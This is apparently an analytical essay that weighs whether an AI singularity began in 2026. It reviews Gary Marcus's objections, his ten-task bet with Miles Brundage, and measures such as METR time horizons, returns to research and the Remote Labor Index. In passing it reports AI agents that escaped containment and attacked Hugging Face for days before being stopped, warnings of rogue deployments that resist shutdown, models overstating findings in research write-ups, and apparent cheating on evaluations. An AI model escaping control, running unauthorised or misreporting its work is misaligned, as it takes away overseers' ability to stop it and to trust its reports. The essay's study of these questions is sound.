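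These are good reasons to doubt Musk's and Diamandis's promises. They don't show whether a singularity has begun, because its early stages would barely affect national statistics. An industry that produces 0.2 percent of a country's output could double its productivity in a year and raise national productivity by no more than about 0.2 percent. Vinge also thought that great wealth was possible without a singularity.

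### Being able to shut AI off

Marcus then addressed the definition closest to the usual one, that "technological growth accelerates beyond human control". He replied that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to", and that they don't mainly because of greed. He regarded the attack on Hugging Face as a drill that a person had started, and said that poorly controlled AI is nothing new.

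Marcus is right about individual systems, because OpenAI did eventually stop its agents. But the definition is about the growth of technology, which no company can stop alone. In this sense, growth can be out of control even if every data centre can be switched off. AI companies are in a similar position to trawler captains. Fishing fleets have emptied whole seas of cod because a captain who stays in port mostly leaves more fish for the others. Vinge made much the same argument about governments in 1993.

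Marcus's later writing strengthens this objection. On 16 September, he compared letting companies such as OpenAI decide what is safe to letting cigarette companies do so. He was also confident that at least 85 percent of the world would support closing or even bombing data centres if AI misuse caused a disaster like Covid-19, but he gave no source for that figure. By the estimates he cites, Covid-19 killed between 19 and 36 million people, so a shutdown that waited for such a disaster would come very late. It would also miss any open-weight models running on private computers.

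Still, it matters whether people can't stop or merely won't, because a law can change what companies are willing to do. This is why Marcus wants regulation so badly. In October he warned on television that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation was not enough, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026). He doesn't expect the machines to resist. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that he did not believe AI was trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon".

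### Merging with machines and predicting the future

Marcus took another definition from a *TIME* interview, which described Kurzweil's singularity as a moment when people merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces and become much smarter. Marcus wrote that we are clearly not there and that it may take decades or even centuries. This is true, but it doesn't count against Kurzweil, whose date for the singularity is 2045. Merging with AI also isn't Kurzweil's most precise definition, which is progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow.

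Marcus gave the least attention to the idea that a singularity makes the future impossible to foresee. He said he didn't think humanity had reached that point and referred readers to a post on X in which an entrepreneur dismissed the recent singularity talk as public relations. In a postscript, he mocked a projection from May, viewed 1.4 million times, that already looked very unlikely to come true. But a failed projection is weak evidence that people can still foresee the future.

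Forecasts that came true would be better support. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled some in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026). He wrote that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed on the warning signs that should come before an AI takeover, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI systems solving famous problems in mathematics. Both had happened by September 2026. His colleagues had therefore foreseen the kinds of events fairly well, though they had not said when to expect them.

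The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has less faith in such lists. After AI systems made unexpected advances in cryptography, he warned in *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that AI will gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance", which is a problem for anyone who plans around a fixed list of what AI will do. The failure to predict these advances doesn't meet Vinge's condition, though, because people have never been good at predicting particular discoveries.

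### The bet with Miles Brundage

Finally, Marcus quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and called the idea that we have reached that point "laughable". His evidence was ten tasks from a bet he had made eighteen months earlier.

He had been trying to arrange such a bet for years. In 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk over his prediction of AGI by 2029. Marcus later offered Musk a million dollars on two occasions and got no answer. On 30 December 2024 he found a taker in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI after six years there. The terms appear in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage). Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

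1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or invented details.
2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters, including what the text only implies.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in *The New York Times*, without obvious fabrications.
4. Pick up the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
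5. Write cogent and persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases.
6. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or a conversation with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays under the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries under the same condition.
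10. Translate arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage should take the bet only if he thinks AI has more than a 91 percent chance of passing. Marcus should take it even if he thinks Brundage is 90 percent likely to win, so we can infer almost nothing about his confidence from the bet. In *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the prediction site Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning.

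A panel that both men accept will judge the result. The judges have broad discretion and may take months. They will decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, so nobody needs to have built a product that does it. As a guide, the limit is a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The AI may be tailored to a task to some extent, but ten unrelated systems wouldn't count. The two men left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

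### How many of the tasks AI can do

In his reply to Altman and Musk, Marcus counted "no more than two" tasks that AI could do. In his 2 September post, he put the number at "approximately zero". The two figures are compatible, but he didn't say in either post which tasks he meant or why his estimate had fallen. In an earlier essay on similar task lists, he had allowed that AI might manage some of them by the end of 2025.

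The novel task is probably the easiest of the ten. AI models can take in a whole book at once and discuss its characters' motives, and a panel could test this with a novel published that week. Judges could still disagree over how many wrong answers "reliably" permits. The film task is harder to judge because the AI must know when to laugh. A system could mark the moments an audience would find funny, but the judges would have to decide whether that counts as knowing when to laugh.

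Legal briefs look achievable too. Courts have punished lawyers for filing briefs that cited cases a chatbot had invented, but an agent can look up every case in a database before it submits the brief. A sceptical judge would then ask whether the brief was persuasive. Obituaries are harder to check, because many facts about a person's life are in no database. The task forbids only obvious fabrications, though, and even *The New York Times* prints corrections. But Marcus considers fabrication one of AI's main remaining weaknesses, so he would presumably want a long run of obituaries without any.

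The video games come closest to testing the ability that Bostrom found missing, because the AI has to learn something new as it plays. An agent with a frozen model could still take notes on the rules, which the terms of the bet do not forbid. Because the bet covers "almost any" game, the panel would need to choose a fair sample that included unfamiliar kinds.

Today's coding agents could pass the coding task if the judges accept a program that works well for its users, but perhaps not if they take "bug-free" literally. If a system leaves an average of one bug in every 10,000 lines, and the bugs occur independently, a 10,000-line program has only a 37 percent chance of containing none. To raise that chance to 95 percent, the system would have to average no more than one bug in about 195,000 lines, a rate few professional programmers come near.

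Judges would have to decide the book and screenplay tasks by taste, because the bet requires only work of prizewinning calibre, not an actual prize. Good judges disagree even about prizewinning novels by people. Most people could never do these tasks, as a reader pointed out in a comment in the bet's first days. The reader thought Marcus had probably got a good deal.

Mathematics has changed the most since Marcus made his count. The two men later agreed on an easier test of translating proofs, in which the AI must convert twenty out of twenty papers from different fields that rely only on theorems and definitions already in formal libraries, or within easy reach of them. A system that gets 95 percent of such papers right would pass only 36 percent of the time. But AI can plainly translate proofs. In October, OpenAI released AI solutions to hundreds of open problems, and *On mass-produced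 math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42 percent came with a complete proof in Lean, a proof-checking program. Anthropic has also used Claude to shorten the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A judge would still have to compare each formal statement with the original paper.

The longest argument is likely to be over whether AI has made a Nobel-calibre discovery. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but Leech and colleagues rated at least three of OpenAI's results at the level of the Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours. A result can be that hard without shifting a paradigm. In *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Brumfiel (2026) reported that mathematicians told NPR they had learned little from OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem,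 which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

The condition about human involvement is also a problem for Altman's claim. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) noted that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of its October results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received on the rest.

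A lenient judge could already pass AI on four tests (the novel, the legal briefs, the proofs and a mathematical discovery), and perhaps on the code and the film as well. A strict judge who required every test to be passed exactly as written could still agree with Marcus's "approximately zero". Brundage can win without a great novel or a great film script, but AI must then pass all eight other tests, including the discovery.

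### Breadth and self-improvement

Marcus's argument from the tasks is sound if Good's definition is taken literally. An ultraintelligent machine has to far surpass people at every intellectual activity, so one clear failure is enough to show that it doesn't exist yet, and even the lenient count leaves several.

But an intelligence explosion could start before such a machine exists, because it needs only a system that is good enough at designing AI systems. None of the ten tasks is to improve an AI system, though the coding and discovery tasks come closest. A machine that passed all ten might still be unable to improve itself. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, the "G" in AGI, so Marcus was using the list to measure something they had not designed it for.

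Aaronson complained in September about sceptics who respond to each new achievement by naming something AI hasn't done yet and asking people to wake them when it does. He did not name Marcus, and the bet is a good defence against the charge, because Marcus wrote down his tasks in 2024 with a deadline and agreed to let other people judge them. His falling count is harder to defend, because AI improved a great deal that summer and he gave no reason for lowering the number.

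### His forecast for the decade

Marcus thinks superintelligence will come someday but "most likely not this decade". He also doubts that our descendants will look back on a single moment as the singularity, and says that if there is one, it won't come this decade. Altman had also said that no one moment is the tipping point, so their disagreement is about speed.

The post gives little support for the date. It lists things AI can't do in 2026, but a forecast for the end of the decade also needs an estimate of how fast AI is improving. Marcus has long experience with exaggerated predictions, including Musk's repeatedly postponed ones. That experience is useful, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether AI systems will take over AI research in the next few years.

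Marcus made a more interesting argument on 7 October, after OpenAI's mathematical results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data in a field where a computer can check the answers. He said OpenAI had revealed too little for anyone to know which, and complained, for instance, that the failure rate was unknown. Three days later, Leech and colleagues reported that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and produced full or partial solutions to 372, or roughly 9 percent.

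If AI's success in mathematics depends on automatic checking, it should carry over to the parts of AI research that a computer can score, such as making a training program run faster, but less well to deciding which ideas are worth a year of work. Marcus's forecast for the decade could then be right despite that success. Some evidence also supports his view that progress is uneven. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than earlier models but worse in many practical ways, and mostly kept using an Anthropic model.

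Marcus maintained his position in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on 13 November, but admitted that he had been wrong about how long the high valuations of AI companies would last, which was much longer than he expected. He thought the bubble was finally bursting and repeated that the Klarna Effect showed generative AI was not as good as advertised.

In December he told a technology conference in Dubai that his "number one" prediction was that nobody would reach AGI in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. The bet with Brundage ends on December 31, 2027.

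## Tests for whether a singularity has begun

Marcus's ten tasks measure how broad AI's abilities are, but not whether AI has begun to improve itself or whether its progress is speeding up. Other tests are needed for that, and several come from the July debate. Riemer and Peter pointed out that people still start every round of improvement, Bostrom said that AI can't keep learning after training, and Jackson and Szczerba both asked whether people still control it. Researchers had already developed measures of how fast AI progresses, how much AI research yields and how AI affects the economy.

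Few of these proposals specify what result would show that a singularity has begun. Anyone who uses the others has to choose a threshold, and part of the disagreement about Altman's claim comes from people choosing different ones.

### AI research without human direction

Anthropic defines full recursive self-improvement clearly, as an AI system designing its own successor without human help. The Decoder reported that in June the company said AI had not reached this point but might do so "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Anthropic also said that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of the work. That percentage doesn't establish how close AI is to the threshold, because decisions differ in importance. Claude could be making the incremental decisions while people choose the major changes of approach, and one such change may matter more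 than a hundred adjustments.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested directly whether models can do AI research. It had two models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups overstated their findings.

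Both models clearly failed if passing means matching the human method. But that is a harsh standard, because people publish the methods that work. Plenty of human researchers presumably tried the same problem and failed, so 15 percent of the published method's gain might be a decent result for one of them. The test also goes out of date quickly. Two newer models did better, though without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method.

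Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran a broader test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as if they were conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

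The agents completed all the engineering without help. They also proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken, but dismissed them on the basis of small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their model budget. A second run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had nearly all the same problems.

This method avoids a weakness of blind peer review, which other developers have used to show that AI can do research. A developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many of them and report only the acceptances. If a mediocre paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, submitting twenty gives an 88 percent chance that at least one is accepted. The original authors know their question too well to accept a mediocre paper by chance, but they also know that a machine wrote the paper and may prefer their own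 approach. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released better models since.

Agents have not done much better in other sciences. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes 15 open research problems that ten scientists supplied, in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents tried all of them, and none of the 135 submissions met all three of the benchmark's conditions. The pass mark is demanding, because an agent that met two of the conditions every time would still score zero.

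The results are very different when a computer can score the work. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat expert humans, including one on training a small language model as quickly as possible. In July OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of Luna, a smaller model, and had saved its researchers several weeks. (Post-training is the later stage in which developers turn a general model into a useful product.) But the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) states that no model in that family reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 experiments with 18 models on a similar speed contest. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* states that the company's researchers have no strong conviction that methods from these contests would work in real training runs.

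OpenAI has reported similar results from its own research. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had an "automated research intern" by September. This system carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to the company's November figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and 79 percent of the work of checking on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

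Google DeepMind has made two statements that are hard to reconcile. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some of the work. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the model's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

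Kavukcuoglu was referring to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models. That is a much weaker condition than Anthropic's, and a lab could meet it while people still made every important decision. The lab may also have sped up between October and late November. But the October report is better evidence because it was a formal assessment of this question, whereas Kavukcuoglu was explaining in an interview why his products were improving.

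### How fast AI is improving

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress. METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, roughly as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human working time, b is how steeply success falls, and h is the time horizon, at which p is one half.

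A model with a long horizon can therefore still be unreliable. When METR introduced the measure, the task length at which a model succeeded 80 percent of the time was about a fifth of its horizon, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. If that still holds, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of 5.4 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes or less.

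The latest measured time horizon for the best public models is 27 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. From 2019 to 2025 they doubled about every 7 months, or a little over threefold a year, according to METR (2026).

For a singularity in the mathematical sense, the doubling time would have to keep shrinking. It has roughly halved, but a trend that changes once and then continues at the new rate is still exponential. Six months of data wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two patterns. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 70 percent as long as the one before. The horizon would become infinite after 12 months, but after six it would be about 104 hours, compared with 86 if the doubling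 time stayed at 3.6 months.

The measurements are much less precise than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate, that interval covers about 13 months of progress. It was wide because the test had too few long tasks, and METR has since added harder ones. Cheating is probably another problem. In June, METR (2026) wrote that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated certain behaviour, presumably attempts to cheat.

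Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and AI is best at those. In tests of judgment, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar limit when it looked for acceleration on several other measures of AI ability. The three that showed it mostly covered programming and mathematics.

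In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the blogger Ramez Naam compared estimates based on METR's trend with data on how agents perform inside AI companies. He extended the trend with a general index of AI ability and estimated that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with an 80 percent success rate. For real work at the same success rate, his central estimate for OpenAI was about 12 minutes and his estimate for Google was about 9 minutes. The trend-based estimate was 133 times the OpenAI figure and 177 times the Google figure.

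Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation Naam was criticising, because METR measured 27 hours at a success rate of only 50 percent. Using the 5.4 hours above shrinks the gap for OpenAI from 133-fold to about 27-fold, which is still large. OpenAI's 46 percent success rate on tasks of two to four hours also suggests that real work is much harder for agents than METR's tests. Naam's critics objected that some of the tasks people give agents at work are impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies.

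The best evidence of a real acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR studied the company's internal data and found that its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. He admitted that Anthropic's public models alone fit a single jump in April, with Claude Mythos Preview, and a normal pace otherwise. The acceleration looks sustained only when the company's unreleased models are included.

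Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The remaining evidence comes late because people can observe faster progress only after a better model exists, a problem METR (2026) described in July. To work out how much of the speedup came from AI, they must also estimate how much came from human researchers and extra chips.

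A runaway would require the speed to keep doubling. Altman's feedback loop depends on algorithms, and public data on them showed no acceleration in the summer. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published in August 2026, covers seven records of efficiency, including chess programs, data compression and the training of small AI models. Language models contributed to two, but none of the seven clearly sped up. Discoveries in mathematics and of software flaws did speed up. Leading companies keep their best algorithms secret, so the public record may lag behind their private progress.

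### The returns to research

Researchers who study intelligence explosions use a number called r to gauge whether a speed-up would sustain itself. This number is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency means how much an AI developer can get out of a given amount of computing power.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number at twice the speed. When r is 2, doubling the total research done so far makes software four times as efficient, so research proceeds four times as fast. The next doubling of that total takes twice as much work but half the time. When r is one half, doubling the total makes software only 1.4 times as efficient. The next doubling still takes twice as much work, so it takes 1.4 times as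 long.

In symbols, let C be cumulative research effort and S software efficiency, in units that make S = C^r. The AI researchers add effort at a rate proportional to S, so

dC/dt = k·S, which gives dS/dt = r·k·S^(2 − 1/r)

This is the equation for growth that reaches infinity, with ε equal to 1 − 1/r. It describes a singularity if r is above 1, exponential growth if r is 1, and growth that keeps slowing down if r is below 1.

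Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden put r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had estimated it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The table shows how long a thousandfold improvement in software would take for different values of r if the first doubling took six months.

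| r | Each doubling of efficiency takes | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long as the last | about 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 12 years |
| 1.0 | the same time | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 1.3 years |

The central estimate implies an explosion, but the range includes almost every possible outcome. Researchers can't easily narrow it because they have to guess how much effort went into past progress. The value may also fall as people and machines use up the easier ideas.

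The calculation assumes that more AI researchers can work just as productively on the same chips, but they may have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four AI companies. Extra researchers could easily make up for scarce computing power in one of their models, but not in the other, which accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter.

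Even a reliable estimate of r above 1 would not show that a singularity had begun. While people do most of the research, better software doesn't produce more researchers, so the feedback loop is incomplete. r is therefore more useful for predicting what would happen after AI passed the test of research without human direction.

### Growth, productivity and paid work

The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for an economic singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He used growth of 20 percent a year, a rate at which an economy doubles in less than four years, as a rough marker for its arrival.

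His tests depend on whether computing can replace other things that people use or buy. If it can, businesses should replace labour with information technology as it gets cheaper, and consumers should shift their spending to the goods whose prices fall fastest. Capital (machines, buildings and software) would then earn a growing share of national income, and productivity growth would keep rising. Otherwise, cheap computing soon stops helping, because the economy still needs nurses, land and steel, which come to dominate its costs.

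Most of the tests came out negative. Consumers weren't shifting their spending in the required way, and productivity growth wasn't accelerating. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital were both rising, as the tests required, but so slowly that Nordhaus's extrapolation still put a singularity about a century away.

His data came from before the current AI boom, but overall growth has not changed much since. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1 percent for 2026, a rate at which output would take more than 22 years to double. US output per hour has grown by about 2 percent a year on average since the 1940s, and the San Francisco Fed estimates that Marcus cited in September showed no sign of a productivity boom. These figures rule out an economic singularity for now, but not an early speed-up in AI research.

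AI companies' revenue would react sooner. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. A singularity requires accelerating growth, but Todd attributes most of this acceleration to the changing mix of companies. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose.

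For example, suppose one company has revenue of $10 billion that grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has $1 billion that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up. Todd's test is whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year once it earns most of the total. If it can, the industry as a whole will have accelerated.

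The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do paid work. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

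That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months, and probably the clearest sign that AI's abilities extend beyond mathematics and code. The score can't keep rising at that rate because the index stops at 100 percent. A score near 100 would mean that AI could do nearly any project of the kind the index covers, which is work that a freelancer can deliver as files without much discussion with the client. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3 percent means that a client who gave it ten projects could expect about four acceptable results and would have to find out which ones they were. This helps explain why the score can rise so fast while national productivity hardly moves.

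### Learning on the job

Bostrom's remark that an AI system is always on its first day at work suggests a practical test. A company could put a system in an unfamiliar office for several months, without letting the developer retrain it, and compare its hundredth job with its first. The standard could be human learning in early aircraft factories, where the labour needed for one plane fell by about 20 percent each time the total number built doubled. At that rate, the hundredth job would take about 23 percent as long as the first, while a system that learned nothing would take the same time for every job.

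To pass, the system should also use its new skill on related jobs without getting worse at old ones. The test doesn't settle whether written notes count as learning. An employer who only cares about the work would count them, but Riemer and Peter would want the model's weights to change.

Researchers have already built models that change their own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a small model read a passage, write its own study material and train on it. The model then answered 47 percent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with 33.5 percent when it trained on the passage alone. But as it learned new passages, it got worse at questions about earlier ones. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, is a large part of why companies still freeze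 their models.

The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues are newer and test something closer to office work. Their agents got dozens of rounds of criticism from AI reviewers, who identified many of the faults that human reviewers found later. Over the six days, the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings and hardly ever changed their approach. They also drifted from explicit instructions, such as the paper's length limit. A new employee would be expected to improve after hearing the same criticism that often. The result shows a weakness in these agents, but it doesn't prove that notes can never be enough, because six days is a short trial and a frozen model with better notes might have done better.

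### Whether people can still stop it

Under the human control test, a singularity would mean that humans have lost control of AI. The clearest example would be an AI system that keeps running while its owner seriously tries to shut it down. Jackson's criteria are stricter because they also require the AI to set its own goals and sustain itself.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not reach this threshold, because they stopped when their processes ended. But they worked for days without anyone at OpenAI stopping them, and later models may be harder to remove. In a June progress report, METR (2026) expected "more robust rogue deployments" to become substantially more plausible within months. These are AI agents that run without permission and are harder to shut down.

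Rather than wait for an accident, a company could hide a harmless agent in its own network, time how long its staff take to find and remove it, and repeat the drill with each new model. That would produce the kind of numbers Szczerba's proposal needs. The drill would be easier than a real case, because an agent playing a part may not try as hard to stay hidden.

Another test is whether people still control the pace of AI development. OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in, but Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks that autumn. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to agree on a common limit to development. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports his warning that AI could greatly speed up the development of its successors as early as 2027, faster than people learn to understand and monitor them.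 If the leading companies agreed on such a limit and kept to it, that would be good evidence that people still control the pace. The lack of an agreement is weaker evidence that they don't, because companies may simply not want one.

### How the verdict depends on the definition

The thresholds below are those a singularity would have to meet.

| Test | Origin | Threshold | Latest reading | Date |
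| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research without human direction | July debate | AI designs a better successor by itself | 15 percent and 2 percent of a human method's gain | October 2026 |
| Pace of progress at AI companies | Earlier research | Pace keeps doubling | About 2 times the earlier pace at Anthropic; no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind | October 2026 |
| Time horizon | Earlier research | Doubling time keeps shrinking | 3.6 months, down from 7; horizon up to 27 hours | November 2026 |
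| Returns to research, r | Earlier research | Above 1, with AI doing the research | About 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6), with people still directing the research | 2025 |
| Economic growth | Earlier research | 20 percent a year | About 3 percent | Forecast for 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Earlier research | Near 100 percent | 41.3 percent | November 2026 |
| Continual learning | July debate | Learns a job as a person does, without forgetting | Agents failed to act on repeated criticism over six days | Mid-2026 |
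| Human control | July debate | AI keeps running despite efforts to stop it | Agents at large for eleven days, then stopped | July 2026 |

No row meets its threshold. The singularity has therefore not begun if it is defined mathematically or as a completed break in the economy or in human control.

The answer is less certain under ABC News's definition, AI that can improve itself. If AI only has to do a substantial part of the work, GPT-5.6 Sol's role in training Luna may already qualify, and METR's findings at Anthropic are even better evidence. If AI has to do all the work alone, the experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues are strong evidence that the definition has not been met. Good's intelligence explosion falls between these two readings. Each generation of AI now helps to build the next, as he expected, but people still choose the direction, and nobody has shown that each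 round brings a larger gain than the last.

Under the gradual definition, in which AI overtakes people at one mental task after another, the singularity has clearly begun. The Remote Labor Index and the time horizon both show this happening quickly, though slower growth would also meet the definition.

Kurzweil's definition is harder to test, because none of these measures shows whether people without enhanced brains can still follow technical progress. A direct test would be to give experts new AI-made results and record how long they take to understand them well enough to use them. If that time grew with every generation of models, even with AI explaining the results, people would be losing the ability to follow progress in the sense Kurzweil meant.

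## Altman's revised claim in December 2026

Between Altman's July interview and his next major statement about the singularity, on 6 December, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Although this made the evidence of fast progress much stronger, Altman now placed the singularity slightly in the future.

### The autumn's results

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow that follows the equations of fluid motion could develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the prize rules allow. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000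 agents found the solution in 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of continuous work by one agent.

Those numbers may understate how much people contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Terence Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* that on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, made with a great deal of AI help.

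In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false meets every condition. Checking every assignment takes about 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, even the best method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. AI found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n. This leaves the larger question of P versus NP open, because 2^√n, for instance, still outgrows every polynomial.

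OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic posted its own. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic wrote that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm ten days earlier with no human input. Lance Fortnow (2026) noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people could at least understand this result.

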